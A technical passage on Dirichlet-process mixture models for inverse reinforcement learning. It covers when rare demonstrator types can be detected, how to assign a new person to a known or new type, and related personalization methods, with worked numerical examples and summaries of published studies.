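Each choice by a member of the small group adds some evidence for a separate reward. Call the average gain $\delta$. The split also incurs the earlier penalty for a separate reward, about half the log of the group's total number of choices per weight. Rajkowski (2016), in *Analysis of the maximal posterior partition*, derives the same kind of cost for mixtures of normals, where a cluster of $n$ points in $D$ dimensions carries a factor of about $n^{-D/2}$. If each of the five makes $h$ choices, the split breaks even when

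$$5h\,\delta = 19.7 + \frac{D}{2}\ln(5h).$$

The table applies this to the two-lane example, with 95 drivers in the main type. The gain takes into account that a single shared reward would shift slightly toward the other five drivers.

| Main type keeps left | Small group keeps left | Gain per choice (nats) | Choices per person, one weight | Choices per person, six weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
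| 88% | 12% | 1.40 | 3 | 4 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.077 | 59 | 100 |
| 88% | 83% | 0.0097 | 490 | 930 |

If each recording contains ten lane choices, one recording per person is enough to tell the groups apart when their preferences are strong and opposite. When the preferences are weak and opposite, each person needs six recordings if the reward has one weight and ten if it has six weights. When the groups differ only slightly, as in the last row, each person needs 49 and 93 recordings, respectively.

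At these break-even figures, the evidence will fall short of the threshold about half the time. In the second row with one weight, each of the five needs about 95 choices, rather than 59, for the evidence to reach the threshold in 95% of samples.

Enrolling more people does not help if the small group stays the same size. Separating five people from 1,000 takes 31.3 nats, or 6.3 per member, compared with 3.9 per member in the study of 100. If the group grows in proportion, to 50 of 1,000, the requirement stays near 4 nats per member. Rajkowski proved a related result for the most probable partition of a normal DP mixture. As the data grow, every cluster that reaches into a given bounded region contains at least some fixed fraction of the observations. A type with a fixed number of members in that region would eventually lose its own cluster in that partition.

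### Absent, merged or missed by the sampler

A rare type can be missing from the results because nobody in the sample has it. If its population share is $p$, the chance of this in a random sample of $N$ people is $(1-p)^N$. The table shows how many people of that type a sample of 100 would contain.

| Share of the population | No members | 1 to 4 members | 5 or more members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 63% | 0.3% |
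| 2% | 13% | 82% | 5% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 43% | 56% |
| 10% | under 0.01% | 2% | 98% |

If 2% of demonstrators belong to a type, a random sample needs 149 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, and more than 450 to have the same chance of including at least five.

Members of a small group can also be present but merged into a larger type. *Powered Dirichlet Process for Controlling the Importance of "Rich-Get-Richer" Prior Assumptions* gives the example of a small news outbreak that a DP absorbs into an existing topic because the two are too similar. Longer recordings help, but only if they include situations where the two types' rewards lead to different behavior.

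For rankings, *Efficiently Learning Mixtures of Mallows Models* (2018) distinguishes the same two causes of failure: no sample comes from a component, or none comes from the part where two components differ. It treats both as trivial and proves that a harder problem remains even when neither occurs. Some mixtures with quite different components produce almost the same rankings, so in the worst case any method needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of components.

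The third cause is slow mixing, in which the posterior favors the split but the sampler never reaches it. To check, the analyst can start a chain with the suspected group already separated and a reward fitted to its members. If the members soon rejoin the main type, the posterior probably favors the merger. If they stay apart while chains that started merged stay merged, the sampler is failing to move between the two groupings, and the analyst needs split-merge moves or a direct comparison of the groupings' probabilities.

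Katupilla and Lakshminath did not run this check on their three-type problem. They tried values of $\alpha$ from 5 to 15, saw no improvement and concluded that the prior was not the limiting factor. Changing $\alpha$ matters so little because it barely changes the split odds. Separating two merged groups of ten trajectories takes 12.1 nats at $\alpha = 5$ and 11.0 at $\alpha = 15$.

With real data, the analyst first needs a suspect group. *Hierarchical Modeling for Rare Event Detection and Cell Subset Alignment* (Cron, Gouttefangeas and colleagues, 2013) suggests scanning regions where the fitted model gives very low probability for observations that occur more often than it predicts. To adapt this to demonstrators, the analyst can list the people whose behavior their assigned reward predicts worst. If there are more of them than the model predicts, the analyst can fit a reward to those people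 and start a chain from there.

### Published detection studies

The IRL experiments provide little evidence about rare types because Choi and Kim, Rajasekaran and colleagues, and Katupilla and Lakshminath all gave every simulated type the same number of trajectories. Rajasekaran and colleagues also found small extra clusters, which show the risk of false alarms. One had five members, so size alone could not have distinguished it from a real group of five.

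The most direct test comes from immunology. Cron and colleagues added known numbers of one type of immune cell to blood samples, at five concentrations from 0.013% to 0.21%, and measured 50,000 cells per sample. Counting the target cells already in the blood, the most diluted sample should have contained about 14 of them and the most concentrated about 113. A hierarchical DP fitted to all the samples together was more sensitive at the lowest concentrations than separate DP mixtures fitted to each sample. Two of the other programs they tried found the cells only at the highest concentration.

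In a simulation with four data sets, DP mixtures fitted separately to each merged a cluster of five points into a larger neighbor. The hierarchical model found all five points because similar clusters were larger in other data sets. Pooling the data also revealed the cluster but assigned it nine points. Sharing reward types across sites could help find rare ones in the same way, though Cron and colleagues warn that a group can still be masked if it is small within each sample and present in only a few samples.

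The limit on the number of components also affected whether the hierarchical model found the target cells in every sample. It did so in three of four runs with a limit of 32, and in every run with a limit of 40 or more. A truncated variational fit could similarly miss a rare reward type if its limit on components is too low.

These results are encouraging, but cells are easier to separate than rewards. Separating 14 cells from a cluster of 5,000 takes about 97 nats of evidence at $\alpha = 1$, or about 7 nats per cell. A cell with clearly different markers can provide 7 nats in one measurement, while a driver with weak preferences would need to make about 90 choices to provide as much.

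Dalmaijer, Nord and Astle (2022), in *Statistical power for cluster analysis*, simulated two groups and varied the distance between their centers. With 160 observations and centers four standard deviations apart, k-means detected equal groups in all 100 simulations, but detected a group with 10% of the observations in only 59. At five standard deviations, it detected the groups in every simulation, whether they were equal or not. Increasing the observations from 80 to 160 did not improve detection of the small group at four standard deviations, partly because detection required a silhouette score of at least 0.5, and that score does not rise just because there are more data. The figures therefore do not carry over to a DP mixture, but they support the conclusion that a small group has to be more distinct than a large one to be detected.

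Genetic data also suggest that a group's distinctness can matter more than its size. *Characterization of a Bayesian genetic clustering algorithm* compared several programs on data from bulls. Two of them failed to separate groups of 179 and 76 animals, presumably because the groups differed little genetically, but every program found a smaller, more distinct group. The true groups were unknown, so this is weaker evidence than a planted group would provide.

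### A planted-group simulation

The formulas above assume one main type and a simple choice. For a real study, the analyst can measure the chance of detection by planting a group of known size:

1. **Keep the study's design.** Use the same number of people, recording lengths, environment and priors. Simulate the majority from the rewards estimated in the real fit.
2. **Choose the rare reward.** Pick the smallest difference that would matter for the study's purpose and a larger one for comparison. Record the gain in nats per decision for each.
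3. **Plant the group.** Give the rare reward to 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 people chosen at random. *Fast and accurate population admixture inference from genotype data* used a similar range, with between 1 and 20 individuals sampled from each of ten populations.
4. **Define detection in advance.** For a group of five, one definition is that at least half of the posterior samples have a cluster with four or more of the planted people and at most one other person.
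5. **Fit the model exactly as in the real study.** Run one additional chain that starts from the planted grouping, to distinguish a merger that the posterior favors from a stuck sampler.
6. **Repeat about 100 times for each group size.** With 100 repeats, a detection rate of 80% has a standard error of 4 percentage points.
7. **Include runs with no planted group.** These show how often the model reports a small type that does not exist. Dalmaijer and colleagues made the same check and had no false alarms with any of three methods.

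This takes 600 fits for one rare reward, counting five group sizes and the runs without a group. If each fit takes 134 seconds, the time Katupilla and Lakshminath needed for 500 sweeps, running them one after another would take about 22 hours.

The analyst then combines the detection rates with the chances of sampling each number of members. Suppose a study of 100 people detects groups of five or more 90% of the time and never detects smaller ones. It would miss a type held by 10% of the population 12% of the time, a 5% type 49% of the time and a 2% type 95% of the time. If false alarms are rare, finding no small group is evidence of about 8 to 1 against a 10% type, about 2 to 1 against a 5% type and almost no evidence against a 2% type.

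## Assigning a new person to a known or a new type

Suppose a study has sorted 50 drivers into groups of 30, 15 and 5, and a carmaker wants to adapt its car to a 51st driver after recording one of her trips. Rerunning the sampler with her data could take hours, but the existing fit already contains most of what the analyst needs to work out her type.

### The rule for one newcomer

The CRP gives the same probabilities in any order, so the analyst can treat the newcomer as the last to arrive. If her data are $X_*$, her type has probabilities

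$$P(c_* = k \mid X_*) \propto n_k\, P(X_* \mid r_k, \eta), \qquad P(c_* = \text{new} \mid X_*) \propto \alpha\, m(X_*),$$

where $m(X_*)$ is the marginal likelihood of her data under a reward drawn from $G_0$. This is the sampler's label update, applied to one person while everything else stays fixed. The table shows an example with $\alpha = 1$.

| Option | Prior weight | Log-likelihood of her trip | Probability |
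|---|---|---|---|
| Group of 30 | 30 | −12 | 8% |
| Group of 15 | 15 | −9 | 81% |
| Group of 5 | 5 | −10 | 10% |
| New type | 1 | −11 (log marginal likelihood) | 0.7% |

The group of 30 has twice as many members as the group of 15 but fits her trip 20 times worse. A new type would be more likely than not only if its log marginal likelihood were above about −6.1.

If each person has one label, $X_*$ should include all of the new person's recordings. If each trajectory is labeled separately, $n_k$ counts trajectories, and her next trip gets its own label. The rule also assumes that she is as careful as everyone else. If she is not, a model with one rationality parameter can fit her carelessness as a different reward, as Zhu and colleagues warn.

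### Choi and Kim's shortcut

Choi and Kim avoid computing $m(X_*)$ by replacing $G_0$ with a single reward $\hat r$, the one that best fits the newcomer's own data and the prior. They then estimate her reward as a weighted average over $S$ posterior samples:

$$\mathbb{E}[r_* \mid X_*] \approx \frac{1}{Z}\Big[\alpha\, P(X_* \mid \hat r, \eta)\, \hat r + \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_k n_k^{(s)}\, P(X_* \mid r_k^{(s)}, \eta)\, r_k^{(s)}\Big],$$

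where $Z$ is the sum of the weights. This takes one single-reward fit and no further sampling.

The shortcut favors new types because it uses her data to choose $\hat r$, while the known types' rewards come from other people's data. If the trip above has a log-likelihood of −7 under $\hat r$, the probability of a new type rises from 0.7% to 29%, and the probability of the group of 15 falls from 81% to 58%.

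The bias grows with the number of reward weights and the width of the base distribution. For a driver in the two-lane example who kept left in 8 of 10 choices, with a base standard deviation of 2, the shortcut overstates the evidence for a new type by a factor of 3.3. With six equally well-informed weights, the factor would be about 1,300.

A Laplace approximation removes most of the bias and still needs only $\hat r$:

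$$m(X_*) \approx P(X_* \mid \hat r, \eta)\; p(\hat r)\, (2\pi)^{D/2}\, |\Lambda|^{-1/2}.$$

Here $p$ is the density of $G_0$, and $\Lambda$ measures how sharply the log posterior curves around $\hat r$. In the two-lane case, the factors after the likelihood multiply to 0.29, close to the exact correction of 0.30. The approximation needs a smooth likelihood, so the planner should use soft value iteration.

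Choi and Kim tested their method on new trajectories from the highway simulator. Its average EVD was 0.30 with a normal base distribution and 0.32 with a uniform one, compared with 0.41 for fitting each new trajectory separately. EM's average was 0.82 with up to six clusters and 4.14 with up to three. This is fairly good evidence that data from earlier drivers help with a new driver. But every new trajectory came from one of the three known driver types, so the test could not reveal the bias toward new types. A harder test would leave one type out of the original data and then use trajectories from that type as the new ones.

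### Averaging over posterior samples

The example used one grouping, but the posterior contains many. The analyst should add up the unnormalized weights across samples and normalize once at the end, as Choi and Kim's formula does. Averaging each sample's probabilities gives a different answer because it ignores the evidence that the newcomer's data provide about the original grouping.

Suppose half the samples have the three groups above. The other half merge the groups of 15 and 5 into one group of 20, whose reward gives her trip a log-likelihood of −11. The probability of a new type is 0.7% in the first half and 3.1% in the second. Her trip is 4.3 times as probable under the three-group samples, so they should now get 81% of the weight, which makes the overall probability of a new type 1.2%. A simple average would give 1.9%.

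Because cluster labels can change between samples, the analyst should report the probability that the new driver shares a type with a particular earlier driver, or with a core group of drivers who almost certainly belong together.

### Updating as more recordings arrive

The log-likelihoods of a person's separate recordings add up if she belongs to a known type, but not if she belongs to a new one, because her first recording is then informative about the reward behind the second. Multiplying separate marginal likelihoods would repeat the penalty for not knowing her reward with each recording.

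Suppose each further trip has the same log-likelihoods under the known types as the first trip, and one new reward gives every trip a log-likelihood of −7. The averaging penalty is 4 nats after one trip and, with six reward weights, about 4 + 3 ln *n* nats after *n* trips.

| Trips | Group of 30 | Group of 15 | Group of 5 | New type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 81% | 10% | 0.7% |
| 3 | under 0.1% | 97% | 2% | 2% |
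| 6 | under 0.1% | 52% | under 0.1% | 48% |
| 8 | under 0.1% | 5% | under 0.1% | 95% |

After three trips she looks almost certain to belong to the group of 15, but after eight she almost certainly does not. A high probability for a known type may therefore mean only that it fits better than the other known types, so keeping the probabilities is better than fixing her label early. A new type that appears only after a very long record may be a small deviation from a known one.

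When several newcomers arrive, assigning each one changes the group sizes used for the next. The analyst can draw a label for each newcomer in every stored sample and reweight the samples by how well they predicted that person's demonstrations. After many newcomers, a few samples will hold nearly all the weight, and the analyst will need to rerun the full sampler. A full run can also recover a rare type that the original fit had merged into a larger one.

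### Choosing the next demonstration

The analyst can often choose which situation to record next. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the starting point with the largest expected information gain about a single demonstrator's reward. To identify a type instead, we can replace the reward in their formula with the type $c$:

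$$\mathrm{EIG}(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau \mid c,\xi}\big[\log P(\tau \mid c, \xi) - \log P(\tau \mid \xi)\big],$$

where $\xi$ is the situation and $P(\tau \mid \xi)$ averages over the current type probabilities. A program estimates this by drawing types, simulating a trajectory from each, and checking how much better the true type predicts it than the average does. If only the starting state changes, the stored Q-values of the known types are enough and the planner does not have to run again.

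The most useful situation for observing a newcomer is the one where their choice is expected to give the most information about their type, which may not be the one where their behavior is hardest to predict. Suppose two types are equally likely. On one road, one type keeps left 88% of the time and the other 12%. On another road, both types go left or right equally often. The newcomer's next choice is equally unpredictable on both roads, but it provides 0.33 nats of information about their type on the first and none on the second. In Bajgar and colleagues' grid experiment, an earlier method that selected for unpredictable actions failed completely for this reason. It repeatedly selected demonstrations starting from a "jail" square that the demonstrator could never leave, where every action was equally good. The information-based method learned more about the rewards and produced better policies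 than the alternatives in both of their test environments.

Their results also bear on how long each recording should be. A whole trajectory was more informative than a single action but less informative than the same number of actions chosen separately. The better option depends on whether people find it easier to drive for a while or to answer isolated questions.

There is no need to learn a person's type if all the plausible types call for the same action. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) therefore also proposes choosing demonstrations by how informative they are about the learned policy's regret, which is the value it loses compared with the best policy. For example, once the data show that braking is better than swerving, learning how much better does not improve a self-driving car's decision.

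### Acting before the type is certain

The most probable type is a poor basis for choosing actions when mistakes could do serious harm. Suppose overtaking on the inside has a reward of 1 for drivers in the group of 15 and −10 for everyone else. For the newcomer after one trip, the expected reward is $0.81 \times 1 - 0.19 \times 10 = -1.09$, so the car should not overtake, even though she probably would. Acting on the posterior mean reward accounts for the less probable types too.

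An action with a positive expected value may still be too risky. If overtaking were worth 3 to the group of 15, its expected value would be $0.81 \times 3 - 0.19 \times 10 = 0.53$, and the car would overtake despite a 19% chance of a large loss. Bajgar and colleagues' second paper offers a stricter standard, which requires the policy's regret to stay within a tolerance $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. With a tolerance of 5 and a required probability of 95%, the car should hold back, because its regret would then be at most 3.

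In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026) tested several ways of acting under this kind of uncertainty. Their system, CODuel, serves simulated students who each ask an AI tutor 24 questions. For each question, it shows answers in two of six teaching styles, and the student picks one. They measured how far both answers fell short of the student's favorite, minus the shortfall that is unavoidable because the two answers must differ in style.

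On the students used for development, drawing one preference pattern at random according to its probability and acting on it increased this loss by 22% compared with CODuel's usual rule, which averages over the patterns and also considers how the student's choice would improve later answers. Considering later answers helped only a little. Leaving this out increased the loss by 3.9% for one group of new students, reduced it by 1.4% for another, and made no clear difference for a third.

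### Adding types as people arrive

CODuel also adds to its list of preference patterns over time. It models students with a mixture of normal distributions, so students who share a pattern can still differ. One very wide component is reserved for students unlike any before. After $n$ students, this component has a weight of at least $\alpha/(\alpha+n)$, the CRP's probability of a new cluster. With the paper's setting, $\alpha = 20$, this minimum is still about 6% after 300 students.

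After each session, CODuel refits the mixture to all the completed sessions:

1. It calculates how strongly each student belongs to each component, using a Laplace approximation to the marginal likelihood.
2. It updates each component from its members' choices and removes any component whose membership adds up to less than one student.
3. It finds the session that the wide component explains better than the learned ones by the largest margin, and starts a new component from that session.

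The last step runs up to three times per session, with a limit of 16 learned components. Because the fit includes all past sessions, CODuel can reassign earlier students when a better-fitting component appears.

On three groups of new students, CODuel removed 44% to 48% of the avoidable loss from showing random pairs, while learning each student from scratch removed 27% to 30%. However, a single normal distribution did about as well as the mixture. Compared with the mixture, it increased the loss by 7.0% in a group built from eight recurring student profiles and reduced it by a little over 2% in the two groups where every student was different. The development group also had eight profiles but showed no clear difference, so it is unclear whether components help when real types exist. The benefit of sharing information is therefore much better established here than the benefit of types. A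 language model played all the students, so the results may not carry over to real ones.

Sharing can also do harm. In a simulated population with no common preferences, using the learned mixture for every newcomer increased the loss by 13%. CODuel prevents this by using the mixture only while it predicts completed sessions better than a model learned from scratch.

FLAIR, a robotics method from *Fast Lifelong Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues, 2022), has no prior on the number of types. When a demonstration arrives, FLAIR tries to imitate it with a weighted average of the actions of its existing policies. If the states this average visits are close enough to those in the demonstration, FLAIR stores the weights. Otherwise it trains a new policy and reward, and keeps them only if they match the demonstration better than the average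 did.

Chen and colleagues tested this on 100 demonstrations, five from basic policies and 95 from random mixtures of them. FLAIR created 17 strategies in one simulated task, 10 in another and 6 in a third. It modeled the demonstrations well, but these totals are not reliable counts of the five underlying policies. The team tuned the cutoff for a good enough match by hand for each task. FLAIR also does not use a new strategy to explain earlier demonstrations, so the total can depend on the order in which demonstrations arrive. Because all the demonstrators shared a task, the strategies are different ways of doing it rather than different goals.

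Blending known strategies is useful when a newcomer falls between them. In a table tennis experiment, a robot learned four strokes from one person, and 28 others then demonstrated their preferred stroke. They rated FLAIR's best blend at 96.6 out of 120 for matching their style, compared with 90.0 for a policy trained from scratch and limited to the same small amount of practice. A DP mixture with exact types would have to assign a player who falls between the four strokes to one of them or create a new type.

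### Adapting from a few examples without types

Some recent methods adapt to a new person without assigning anyone to a type. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) score a language model's responses with a weighted sum of a few base reward functions, where each user has their own weights. They train the starting weights so that a single gradient step on a new user's comparisons gives good predictions.

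Cai and colleagues' method correctly predicted 64.9% of new users' choices between chatbot responses, compared with 64.2% for a single model fitted to everyone using the same underlying features. The gain was also small for text summaries, at 69.0% compared with 67.8%. An existing method that describes each user as a blend of a few prototype preferences did worse than the single model on both data sets, which suggests that a poor grouping can reduce accuracy. For the tenth of new chatbot users whose choices Cai and colleagues' method predicted worst, it was right only 38% of the time. Part of that must be chance, since each user had only about three test conversations and any method would predict some users' choices badly.

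*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* avoids even the gradient step. A trained network reads a few of the newcomer's choices and predicts the next one. A simple version was right 94% of the time for simulated people like those in training, but only 78% of the time for people from a different population. Adding response times raised accuracy for the different population to 89%, because people decide faster when their preference is strong. In a food-choice experiment with 42 real participants, response times raised accuracy for an unfamiliar group from 63% to 71% after 16 examples.

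The paper proves that its simple network can't adapt correctly to every newcomer from choices alone, even with unlimited data. This limit comes from the network, because ordinary logistic regression under the same Bradley–Terry model recovers a person's weights from enough varied comparisons. A DP mixture can also learn an unfamiliar reward from choices, because a new type starts from the base distribution rather than from the people already seen.

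The analyst can choose between these approaches by repeating the earlier comparison of the mixture with a single normal distribution of rewards, testing on held-out people and giving each model only a few recordings per person. Even if the normal distribution predicts just as well, the mixture is still useful when the system must recognize a person unlike any it has seen before, for example so that it can ask for another demonstration before acting.
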